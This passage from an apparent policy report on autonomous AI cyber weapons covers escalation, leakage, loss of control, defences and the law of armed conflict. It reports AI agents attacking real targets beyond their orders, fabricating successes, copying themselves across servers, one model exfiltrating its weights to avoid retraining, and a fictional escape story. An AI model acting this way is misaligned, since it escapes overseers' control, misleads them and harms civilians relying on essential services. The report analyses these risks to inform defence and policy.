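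David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have already knowingly attacked the wrong targets. His opposition is unsurprising, since he founded an organisation that campaigns for a halt to AI development, but the Hugging Face attack bears out his claim about past attacks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, takes the opposite view, arguing that American forces must stay ahead because "bad actors" will use the technology whatever the rules. This is a good argument for strong defences but a weaker one for an attack agent with minimal oversight, since owning such an agent does not stop another country's agent from getting in.

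### From an intrusion to a crisis

In a hypothetical case, one state's agent is spying on another's power company and starts copying itself to more machines. The company's defensive agents notice and cut those machines off. So far, the response has stayed inside the victim's network and hurt nobody else. The US Army is funding defences of this kind through Project Griffin, which aims to build agents that detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond without waiting for people.

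The danger grows if the software retaliates outside the defending state's own network. Suppose the state has authorised it to disable any server an attack comes from. The attacker may have taken over a server belonging to a hospital in a third country, in which case the defending state would be attacking a country it had no quarrel with.

A state that finds such an agent in its networks has to work out what it was there to do. Spying on a power company's files requires much the same access as cutting the power. An agent that is copying itself looks more like preparation for sabotage, even if it is only trying to keep its access. In earlier crises, leaders could call each other and explain. If the agent is built not to report back, the attacking government might not know what its own weapon had done. It could truthfully deny ordering an attack, but the other side would have little reason to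 believe it.

Such a misunderstanding would be most dangerous in a network connected with nuclear weapons. Some satellites and communication links carry both ordinary military traffic and nuclear warnings or orders. An agent sent to disrupt the ordinary traffic could interfere with the nuclear traffic too, or could enter these systems while looking for something else. The victim might conclude that someone was trying to disable its warning systems before a first strike, and would have perhaps minutes to decide what to do. Discovering the agent would be alarming enough to have this effect, even if it had damaged nothing.

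Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues argue in *The Cyber Defense Review* that the conditions surrounding autonomy in cyberspace reinforce one another, so governments can't resolve one without addressing the others. The example above fits their argument. Faster attacks create pressure for automatic replies, which leave less time to find out who was responsible. A state that doubts it will have time may prepare to act first.

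### How far the "flash war" analogy holds

Writers on military autonomy use the term *flash war* for a conflict that machines escalate before people can intervene. The term comes from the "flash crash" on American markets on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' investigation, an automated program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Fast trading programs bought some and quickly sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Prices collapsed, then the exchange's own safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds and the price began to recover.

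The comparison holds in one respect, because each program followed sensible rules and the harm came from how the programs reacted to one another. The same could happen between an attacking agent and a defending one, and testing either alone would not reveal it. Machines competed against each other on a small scale in DARPA's 2016 contest, but the organisers controlled the network and the rules.

The analogy is misleading about speed. A trading program can sell at once to anyone, but an agent can strike back only at a system it can reach, and getting into a new one takes time. The Cairn agents needed about 23 hours for each shop. An automatic exchange of attacks lasting seconds would be possible only between states that had already planted agents in each other's networks and authorised them to strike without asking. A dead hand would meet both conditions, but ordinary espionage does not, even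 if agents do all of it.

Software in a power company's network normally cannot launch a missile, so a cyber conflict would become an armed one only if people ordered an armed attack or a government had automated that decision.

A war between agents would probably build more slowly than a market crash and be much harder to end. The 2010 crash ended because the programs were trading on an exchange that could pause them all. Rival militaries have no shared authority that could pause their agents. Regulators could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no one can undo a wiped database or a night without power.

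### What people do in simulated crises

Research with human participants is fairly reassuring about the risk of escalation. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) ran a survey experiment in which Americans read about attacks that differed in their means and effects. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they thought the harm was comparable. Schneider had also seen that players rarely answered cyberattacks with armed force in wargames at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016.

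A survey of the public is weak evidence of what a president would do, and wargame players know that nobody will die. But the two methods have different faults and produce similar results. Those results also fit the historical record, since decades of state hacking have almost never led to armed retaliation.

Nuclear systems are a partial exception. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players, who worked in teams as a government's senior leaders during a crisis. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, and some learned that they had an exploit against the opponent's system. Fear of losing the ability to fire did not push teams with the vulnerability to use nuclear weapons immediately, but it did encourage them to automate launch decisions or hand them to lower commanders in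 advance. The greater danger came from teams with the exploit, because confidence in it led them to plan more aggressive attacks on the opponent's nuclear forces.

AI agents could make that second danger worse. Agents sometimes report false successes, as Claude did when it invented passwords. If an agent reports that an enemy's missiles can be disabled, its government has no safe way to check.

The studies also leave out volume. They show that a single cyberattack is unlikely to start a war, whereas agents would allow states to carry out many more of them. If each attack has a chance *p* of starting an armed conflict, independently of the others, then

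chance of at least one conflict in *n* attacks = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A low risk per attack is reassuring only if the number of attacks stays low. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a hundred attacks carry a combined risk of 1%, and 5,000 carry a combined risk of 39%. Nobody knows the value of *p*, but it probably falls as governments get used to intrusions and rises in a crisis, when they are more likely to assume the worst.

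### What language models do in them

Simulations in which language models make the decisions have turned out much worse. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games opened peacefully, some with an invasion and some with a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly and unpredictably, and they tended to build up arms. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and safe. These models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

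Newer models did not behave more peacefully in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

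The deadline effect is the most relevant finding here because automated attacks would add time pressure. The 95% figure is much less relevant because it comes from games that Payne designed as nuclear crises, where the models were given nuclear options and may have recognised that the contest was fictional. Human players also use nuclear weapons more freely in games than leaders have in reality. The models also played heads of government, a role no state has given them. An agent in a power company's network would face choices such as whether to copy a file or shut down a server, and neither experiment tested choices of that kind.

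The simulations show that a model with good safety training can still escalate if the situation seems to call for it. This is a strong reason to keep models out of decisions about retaliation, and it would count against a cyber dead hand even if the agent could tell a real attack from a broken cable.

Researchers who forecast the arrival of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) expect states to use them to damage one another more regularly, but mostly below the level that would provoke a war. They consider an accidental nuclear crisis uncertain but serious enough to prepare for. This forecast seems about right for agents that follow orders, because states have had good reasons to limit cyber conflict and cheaper attacks don't remove those reasons. It is less secure for agents that exceed their orders, because a government's restraint doesn't limit software it no longer controls.

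### How the weapons would reach criminals

State cyber weapons have leaked before. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency had developed in secret. The WannaCry malware used it the next month, and NotPetya the month after. Microsoft had already released a patch, so the damage fell on organisations that had not installed it.

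A leaked agent could stay dangerous for longer than a leaked exploit. An exploit loses most of its value as people install the patch, but an agent that can write new exploits doesn't depend on any one flaw. Whoever copied the agent would still need a capable model and the hardware to run it, which is some protection. But the scaffold is ordinary software, so a criminal could connect it to an open-weight model and switch to better models as they came out.

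Such a weapon could also get out through contractors, whom governments often hire for cyber operations. Some contractors have their own sidelines, and members of APT41, a group that works for the Chinese state, also attacked video-game companies for personal profit. Criminals have long used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program for testing a company's defences. Using the weapon may also let the victim obtain it, because an agent has to put at least part of itself on the victim's computers. ECHOTRIBBLE's self-deletion would reduce that risk, but an agent that copies itself to a thousand machines and successfully deletes each copy 99.9% of the time would still leave one behind on average.

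Criminals may not need to steal anything, though. The cases from 2025 and 2026 show that they had built working attack agents from commercial and open models before ECHOTRIBBLE had a contract. The best exploits, such as EternalBlue, started in intelligence agencies and leaked, but attack agents depend on general-purpose models made by companies, so criminals and states draw on much the same supply. States will probably keep an advantage in patience, intelligence about their targets and access to unfiltered models, but criminals already have the basic idea.

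Part of the US government's answer is to fix vulnerable systems quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Defense One (2026) that officials had to consider what Mythos could do to rural hospitals and wastewater plants, so that these could be patched "before adversaries get the same ability". These places often have few security staff and old equipment that they can't easily take offline. Finding their flaws quickly helps only if someone has the time and money to fix them. Until a flaw is fixed, an agency that keeps it secret for its own weapon also leaves systems at home exposed to attack.

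## Could people lose control of such a weapon for good?

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program, later called the Morris worm, that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He did not intend it to do damage. The worm usually left a machine alone if a copy was already running there. But Morris worried that administrators would fake that signal to keep the worm out, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until machines became unusable. Within a day the worm had reached thousands of computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. Morris had a friend send out instructions for stopping it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late.

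Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm's code, found the flaws it exploited and circulated fixes. Administrators cleaned most of the machines within days.

NotPetya, a cyberweapon Russia released in 2017, had no off switch. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to an accounting program, spread by itself through connected networks, and scrambled the data on each machine. It soon stopped spreading, largely because it disabled the computers it needed to spread and had few ways to reach new networks. Victims then had to rebuild their systems, and the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers.

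In both cases the makers lost control within hours, but the outbreak ended because the code could not change. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that every earlier worm had a fixed set of exploits, so people could stop it by patching the flaws it used. A weapon that writes new exploits might keep spreading after the first round of patches.

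### Three pathways and a story

The researchers who defined the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) describe three ways its operators could lose control of it:

- *Misalignment*: the system pursues something its operators did not want. For example, an agent built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads to civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.
- *Takeover by an adversary*: a rival state gets into the agent's command channel and turns it on its owner.
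- *Failures among interacting agents*: several agents each work as designed, but together they cause outages that nobody planned, perhaps in allied countries.

The most direct evidence is for misalignment, since AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026. Takeover is also plausible, because researchers have often redirected AI agents by hiding instructions in text the agents read. The thief would still control a stolen weapon, though, unless they lost control of it too. Failures among interacting agents would resemble the stock market flash crash of 2010.

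None of these makes the loss permanent. If a misdirected agent runs on its owner's servers, the owner can switch them off.

The same researchers illustrate a permanent loss of control with a short story set in 2029. American intelligence agencies are testing a prototype HACCA in a sealed environment, and they give it access to its own model so it can practise making backups. It passes the test, then breaks out into a classified network. Engineers notice many hours later and spend weeks cleaning up. Months afterwards, security companies in several countries report a new attacker that often targets cloud providers. Analysts recognise its methods but can't tell the public what they know.

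Stories like this are common in writing about loss of control. They help people plan, but they aren't evidence that the events are likely. This one leaves two of the hardest steps unexplained. Nobody in the story knows how the agent crossed from a classified network to the internet, and the story omits how it obtained computing power for the months in between. The story also depends on the testers' choice to leave the model within the agent's reach, since the agent could not otherwise have copied it.

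### What lasting independence would take

The researchers list five tactics that a HACCA would need to operate without human support. It would also need all five to stay out of human control.

| Condition | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Set up and maintain infrastructure | Enough suitable chips, and access to a copy of its own model |
| Coordinate its copies | Working links between them, and a way to settle on a plan with nobody in charge |
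| Acquire computing power and money | Whether sellers check who is buying, and whether owners notice theft |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | Whether defenders recognise the system and can act together across companies and countries |
| Adapt and improve | Spare computing power, good data and engineering skill |

A weapon under human control can leave some of this work to its operators. One that has escaped control must manage without them, so its weakest skill limits what it can do. In one set of tests, AI agents could rent cloud computers through a provider's software but failed every check on the customer's identity. Future agents might forge documents or hire people to help, though any helper could talk to the police.

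Self-improvement may be less of a bottleneck. A system could cheaply rewrite its own scaffold, which can improve its performance considerably, but only up to the limits of the model. Training a leading model from scratch costs between $100 million and $1 billion, which the researchers think a rogue system could hardly raise in secret.

The system would also have to keep pursuing its aims while its operators tried to reprogram it or shut it down. If its goals shifted, they could become harmless as easily as they could become worse. The researchers therefore expect early HACCAs that escape to fail quickly. They are more worried that later ones could become self-sustaining without anyone noticing in time.

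### The argument from copying

Dubber and Lazar think the danger is closer than that. Their case concerns the military AI cyber agent (MAICA), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A physical weapon that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts.
2. Software needs none of these, and it can copy itself.
3. Copies can spread across many countries and hold backups of one another's parts, so the system survives the loss of some machines.
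4. Defenders would have to find every copy, and with billions of devices online they might never know that they had.
5. States will design these agents to attack electricity, water and fuel supplies, because they see threats to such services as a source of power over their rivals.

If all five premises hold, a MAICA that people had lost control of could threaten essential services indefinitely. Dubber and Lazar stress that the argument doesn't require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They complain that AI safety researchers have mostly described loss of control vaguely, while military ethicists have focused on armed robots, where losing control of a single machine is more like an industrial accident.

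The second premise is too strong, because software needs chips and electricity, and somebody has to pay for them. An agent still differs from a drone, though less sharply, because it can steal computing power over a network, while a drone can't steal fuel.

The fourth premise is true, but a copy that nobody can find may also be unable to do anything. The worm Conficker, which appeared in 2008, remained on hundreds of thousands of computers for years after its makers had abandoned it, but by then it caused little trouble. An agent's forgotten copies would be more worrying than Conficker's if they could learn new attacks, but they would need a working model to do so.

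The fifth premise is a prediction about governments. Cyber operations have rarely won political concessions, so states might come to want these agents mainly for spying. That would make a catastrophe less likely, though an agent spying inside a power company has much of the access needed for sabotage.

### Fragility, size and a ban

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections, including the one discussed earlier, that such agents would be too fragile to work unsupervised. They accept that their reply doesn't settle this one. Fragility matters even more after an escape. A fault that appears once a month is tolerable in an agent on a two-week mission if its operators repair it afterwards. An escaped agent has nobody to repair it, and its copies may all share the fault.

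Another objection is that AI models are so large that defenders would notice them being copied. Dubber and Lazar reply that in several breaches, including those at the health insurer Anthem and the phone company AT&T, hundreds of gigabytes left the victims' networks without anyone noticing in time. They add that a MAICA need not put the full model on every machine. These are good replies about moving a model, but running one is harder to overlook, because it occupies expensive chips for as long as it runs, and the chips' owner usually wants to use them.

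The last objection is that states could agree not to build such weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt it, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't prove what it has without revealing the flaws its weapons rely on. Code also leaks, as the National Security Agency's exploits did, and a ban might make defenders complacent. A ban would therefore not stop everyone. But Dubber and Lazar also argue that competition pushes states to field these agents before testing them properly, so an agreement that slowed even a few large states could prevent some escapes.

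### The price of a stolen home

The cost of running a model limits how many copies could keep running. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a model with 122 billion parameters that fits on two high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting the pair costs $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $840 to $1,340 a week.

The first model good enough for a HACCA may be much larger. The researchers who defined the term guess at 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. At the lower figure, and at two bytes for each parameter, the chips needed just to hold the model number

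1 trillion × 2 bytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 25

At the same prices, running one copy would cost about $10,500 to $16,800 a week. In the worst of the cloud thefts described earlier, attackers ran up $1 million. That amount would run one copy for more than a year, or a hundred copies for less than a week.

A lost agent could try to spread one copy of itself over many weaker machines instead. Dubber and Lazar concede that delays between distant machines would slow it down. If the model were split into ten parts, with a delay of a twentieth of a second between parts, each token would take at least half a second, and a 10,000-token piece of reasoning would take about 83 minutes. That might be fast enough for long-term spying, but not for acting faster than a defender. Dubber and Lazar regard the delay as an engineering problem that a rich state could solve within a few years.

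A lost agent's chances of survival would improve over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. If that continued for three years, an agent that now needs 25 chips would need between one and three. Defenders' models would also need fewer chips, but a lost agent could run on many more machines.

### What has copied itself so far

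"Self-replication" can mean three things, and people sometimes present evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

| What happens | What it requires | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A program copies itself | A way into the next machine | Worms have done this since the 1980s |
| An agent copies a model and gets it running | A way in, plus suitable chips and storage | Several models have done this in tests on easy targets |
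| A population of copies sustains itself | New copies appearing at least as fast as defenders remove old ones, for months | No public case |

AISI found that models' success rate on its self-copying tasks, run in controlled settings, rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. RepliBench, a related set of tests from 2025, split self-copying into skills such as obtaining computing power and setting up a copy. Given ten tries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed most of the task groups, but nobody tested it on the whole process in sequence.

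Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the sequence. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests. The rates below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Agent | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
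| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Openly available | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stayed on their companies' servers. Their scores therefore measure skill at breaking in and setting up a model, not the ability to escape from Anthropic or OpenAI. The Qwen agents did copy their own weights, which anyone can download.

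In a separate trial, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped it.

The targets were very easy. Each had one simple flaw, no active defences and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The researchers had also supplied machines with the right chips and told the agent where to look. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines on the open internet that have both the right chips and flaws a current model could exploit.

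Guan and colleagues tested an AI-driven worm on a more varied, isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and small connected devices, all of which had common weaknesses. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps from the original. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

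The worm needed only one graphics chip to run its model. Copies on weaker machines sent their queries to copies on machines with such a chip. Guan and colleagues say that the network therefore had no single point whose removal would stop the worm. This is true as long as several machines with these chips are infected. But those machines are also the obvious targets, because a copy that cannot reach any model can no longer plan.

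Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining AI threats "are no longer theoretical". Their worm supplied its own reasoning for a week, which is an important result, but no one tried to remove it, and they deliberately gave it no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It also notes that ordinary measures, such as isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords, would still block the worm's routes.

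Researchers told the agent to spread in all of these experiments, so the results show ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously in its evaluations. Other researchers have seen attempts under particular pressures. When they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that described plans to retrain it to obey harmful requests, it took an apparent chance to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The distinction may matter less for a weapon, because a state could build in the instruction to spread and then be unable to withdraw it.

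### When would a population grow?

A simple model shows what separates an outbreak from a lasting population. Let *b* be the number of new copies that each copy makes in a week, and *d* the share of all copies that defenders then remove. Each week,

copies next week = copies this week × (1 + *b*)(1 − *d*)

The population holds steady when (1 + *b*)(1 − *d*) = 1, which gives

*d* = *b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

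If every four copies make one new copy a week, *b* is 0.25 and the break-even point is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20. The population shrinks only if defenders remove more than 20% of it every week. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| New copies per copy each week (*b*) | Share removed each week (*d*) | Copies after 26 weeks, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | About 2,100 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
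| 0.25 | 0.30 | About 3 |
| 0.125 | 0.10 | About 140 |

Small differences in the share that defenders remove lead to very different outcomes. Defenders can also win by making copying harder. In the last row, halving *b* cuts the final population from about 2,100 to about 140 without defenders removing a larger share.

A *b* of 0.25 means far slower copying than any seen in the laboratory, where a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. This value is based on the assumption that suitable machines are scarce and hard to enter. Scarcity would also make the model less accurate over time, because *b* would fall as the easy targets ran out. NotPetya stopped spreading partly because it ran out of easy targets.

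The model also assumes that defenders remove a steady share of copies, but in practice removal comes in jumps. If all the copies have the same weakness, one discovery could eliminate nearly all of them at once. That is roughly what happened to the worm WannaCry in May 2017, when a security researcher registered a web address he had found in its code and unknowingly triggered an off switch. A single discovery would not have this effect if the copies differed from one another.

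Defenders can't start removing copies until someone notices the problem. If they did nothing for the first four weeks and then removed 30% a week, about 13 copies would remain after 26 weeks, compared with 3 if they had started immediately. Organisations typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to figures from the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

When few copies remain, averages become misleading. If the expected number is three, the actual number could easily be zero, which would end the outbreak, or there could be one hidden copy that starts spreading again once people stop looking. Defenders also tend to work hard when copies are everywhere and lose interest when few are left, which could hold the population near some tolerable level for years. The researchers who defined the HACCA consider a chronic nuisance like this possible, much like ordinary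 cybercrime. They think a worse outcome would require something to give the system an advantage, such as a government that sheltered its computers in return for money or stolen secrets. They call such a deal highly speculative, since the system would have to be a skilled negotiator and most states would be afraid of it.

### Defences, and how far anyone has tested them

Protecting model weights from theft would delay the spread of the most capable systems. RAND researchers have identified 38 ways of stealing weights and set out five levels of security to match increasingly skilled attackers. But this protection would not help against the open-weight models that Guan and Air used. Refusals and usage limits also don't help once a model runs on an attacker's machine, and people can train a model to stop refusing.

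Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their own rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously, then dropped that requirement in 2026. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category that no longer delays a release. Both changes came while models' measured ability was rising fast.

Defenders can look for signs that a model has been copied, such as the transfer of a very large file followed by heavy chip use. Companies that develop AI do these things every day, so the signs are clearest in places such as a hospital or a water company, where nobody expects them. Defenders have also long used decoy machines against human intruders, and one captured an AI agent's instructions in 2026. Dubber and Lazar also suggest feeding a MAICA corrupted data to make it malfunction, but nobody has publicly tested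 that against a system of this kind.

Limiting access to computing power could hinder a lost agent, because computing power is the scarcest thing it needs. Cloud companies already check customers' identities and look for sudden jumps in use. Agents have failed identity checks in tests, which suggests that this works against some of them. These measures are less useful when an agent steals computing power from a legitimate customer. Dozens of providers in rival countries might also have to shut down the right machines within days, and coordination on that scale is untested.

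Patching software and dividing networks into sealed sections have the best record as defences because they have slowed every kind of worm. They reduce *b* whether or not the attacker uses AI. The main problem is that many organisations still don't do them well. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and fix flaws before a hostile one arrives, but this would help only if the adapted worm's owners could control it.

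Builders could also give the weapon an off switch. Stuxnet had an expiry date, which worked because its code could not rewrite itself. An agent that can edit its own scaffold might remove such a limit, deliberately or by mistake. If the off switch works remotely, an enemy who finds it can use it too. The researchers who defined the HACCA want secure controls to be a condition of deployment, but they acknowledge that many of their proposed safeguards are immature and untested against systems this capable.

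If all of that fails, essential services still need a way to run without the affected computers. Dubber and Lazar call for manual controls, paper records and ways to communicate that don't depend on the network. Manual control worked in December 2015, when hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored supply within hours. A utility that no longer has manual switches, or staff who know how to use them, could not do the same. Utilities can test this in advance by disconnecting their control networks for a day and checking whether service continues.

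## What does the law require of people who use such weapons?

Governments wrote most of the relevant law before autonomous cyber weapons existed, but it applies to them. It binds the states, commanders and operators who use the weapons, not the software. In peacetime, the main rules protect countries from interference and force. During an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict adds rules about what each side may attack and how.

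Suppose a country at war orders an AI agent to disable a server that schedules fuel deliveries for the enemy's army. Lawyers have reviewed the agent and the exploit it carries. The exploit fails because the enemy has patched the flaw, so the agent writes a new exploit, which shuts down the whole machine that hosts the server. A civilian hospital keeps its records on the same machine, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away for two days.

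### Reviewing a weapon that changes

The first legal check comes long before anyone orders a weapon's use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, any member state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article also covers new means and methods of warfare, so it matters little here whether Schmitt is right that offensive cyber capabilities are methods and not weapons.

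The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty. American forces review their weapons anyway, and a 2011 Air Force instruction required reviews of cyber capabilities too. The ICRC thinks every state has a similar duty to review its weapons, because every state must ensure respect for the laws of war.

Reviewers look at a weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. They would reject a worm that wiped any computer it reached, because nobody could aim it at a military target. The military lawyers Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland have proposed a nine-step review for cyber capabilities. It starts with the software's design, including its predictability and safeguards, because reviewers can't judge the legal effects of something they don't understand.

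When software picks the target, reviewers also have to examine how it chooses. They can read fixed instructions like Stuxnet's, but they have to learn about an AI agent mostly by testing it. If an agent passes a series of independent tests without one unlawful result, then at 95% confidence

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

An agent that passes 300 tests without a failure could still fail 1% of the time, or about 50 times in 5,000 operations. Even this estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the field as in tests, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

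The review gets even harder if the agent writes new attack code afterwards, because a change in what a weapon does normally requires a new review. If every new exploit counts as a new weapon, a lawyer has to clear each one before use, and the agent loses much of its speed. Otherwise, the weapon in use no longer resembles the one the lawyers approved.

A sensible compromise is to review the agent as the weapon and approve its future exploits only within stated limits. The lawyers in the example could have approved only new exploits that affect the army's server alone, which would have ruled out shutting down the whole machine. But the agent could stay within that limit only if it could detect what else the machine was running.

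### Entering another country's systems

If the two countries had been at peace, the order would first have raised a question of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. The Tallinn Manual reports that most of its experts think a state violates another's sovereignty if it disables computers there. In 2018, Britain's attorney general rejected a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. On the British view, an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) describes this dispute without taking a side.

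The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Wiping a country's voter rolls before an election, as in Dubber and Lazar's example, would be a clear breach. Spying usually doesn't breach the rule, because it doesn't force the victim to do anything.

The rules on sovereignty and non-intervention are the same when software picks the target. Haataja argues that legality depends mainly on the nature and extent of the effects in the other country. A government whose AI agent disables the wrong ministry therefore can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that no official chose that ministry. Intention matters more for non-intervention, since coercion normally implies an attempt to force a government's decision. If an agent accidentally breaks an election system while spying, the operation might violate sovereignty without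 being an unlawful intervention.

An agent that abandons the approved exploit and writes another raises a harder legal problem, because the planners never assessed what the new code would do. Haataja is fairly unconcerned about offensive operations because their planners generally know the expected effects in advance and can design the software to stay within the law. That was largely true of Stuxnet but is much less true of such an agent.

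### When a cyber operation becomes force

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. Destroying centrifuges probably qualifies, while taking a ministry's website offline for an hour does not. A state that suffers a lesser violation may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop. Countermeasures can't involve force.

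Choosing targets by software is hardest in an automatic "hack-back", in which a defensive system strikes the computers that seem to be attacking it. The system would have to judge how serious the attack is, which state is behind it and how much damage a lawful response may do. Haataja considers this much harder than a planned attack, because a mistake could hit an uninvolved country.

Margulies is more willing to automate the response. He argues that an unduly strict reading of proportionality would reward whoever attacks first, so victims should get some leeway in judging how strongly to respond. In return, they would have to take four kinds of precaution where feasible:

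- *Reconnaissance*: map the adversary's network before any attack.
- *Coordination*: have more than one system involved, including one that watches the agent.
- *Repairs*: help to fix damage that the response causes, including in third countries.
- *Review*: regularly check how the agent performs in the field.

He accepts that the law does not yet fully require this. He claims only that a state that takes these steps already has better evidence that it acted with care.

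The watching system is a good idea and would have been useful in the hospital case. Reconnaissance is more awkward because mapping a rival's network usually means breaking into it in peacetime, so two states that both followed this advice could alarm each other before either had done anything else. The promised repairs also depend on victims being willing to install a patch from the government that damaged their computers.

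If the defensive agent responds by writing a new exploit, nobody has estimated the exploit's effects. It is safer to let software respond automatically on domestic networks but require a person to approve any response that reaches networks abroad.

### Attacking during a war

Once the war has begun, the commander in the example must follow three more rules. *Distinction* requires attacking only military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of *precautions* requires doing everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

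The fuel server is a military target. The machine it runs on serves both the army and a hospital, so the commander would have to weigh the harm to patients before attacking that machine. Lawyers disagree about whether merely disabling a computer counts as an "attack" under these rules, but the disagreement matters less here because the law gives hospitals special protection in all military operations.

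A commander can ensure that humans make the legal judgments by choosing the target and estimating the harm beforehand. Stuxnet's makers fixed its target and expiry date in advance, and some lawyers think it would have met these rules if there had been a war.

An agent that picks its own targets must also decide whether a computer is civilian and how much harm is too much. Some lawyers doubt that software can do this on crowded networks. They would allow an attack without live human control only in rare cases, such as an attack on a known military target with no connection to civilian systems.

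Some of that scepticism predates modern agents, which can read a server's files and work out that it belongs to a hospital. But an agent may recognise a protected target and still attack it. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, carried on attacking a company that it had recognised as real.

The new exploit also invalidates the commander's estimate of civilian harm, which was based on the old exploit. Someone who learned of the change could stop the attack. An agent that is out of contact would have to stop by itself whenever its approved method failed, and would lose much of the flexibility that makes such agents attractive.

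The law judges commanders on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time:

| What the commander knew | Was the order lawful? |
|---|---|
| The hospital shared the machine, and the agent might shut it down | Probably not, unless the commander restrained the agent or the military advantage justified the harm |
| Nothing about the hospital, although mapping the network would have revealed it | Probably not, because the commander skipped a feasible precaution |
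| Nothing about the hospital, after careful checks and with sensible limits on the agent | Probably, though it is unsettled whether anything the agent had discovered counts as the state's knowledge |

The enemy must also keep military systems apart from civilian ones as far as feasible. It may have breached this duty by putting an army's fuel schedule on a hospital's machine, but the attacker still has a duty to protect the hospital.

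### Who answers for the hospital?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Haataja treats an autonomous capability as a tool with no legal identity of its own. On that view, the state can't blame the tool for disobeying, any more than it could blame a missile for going off course. If an attack it carries out breaks the law, the state owes reparation.

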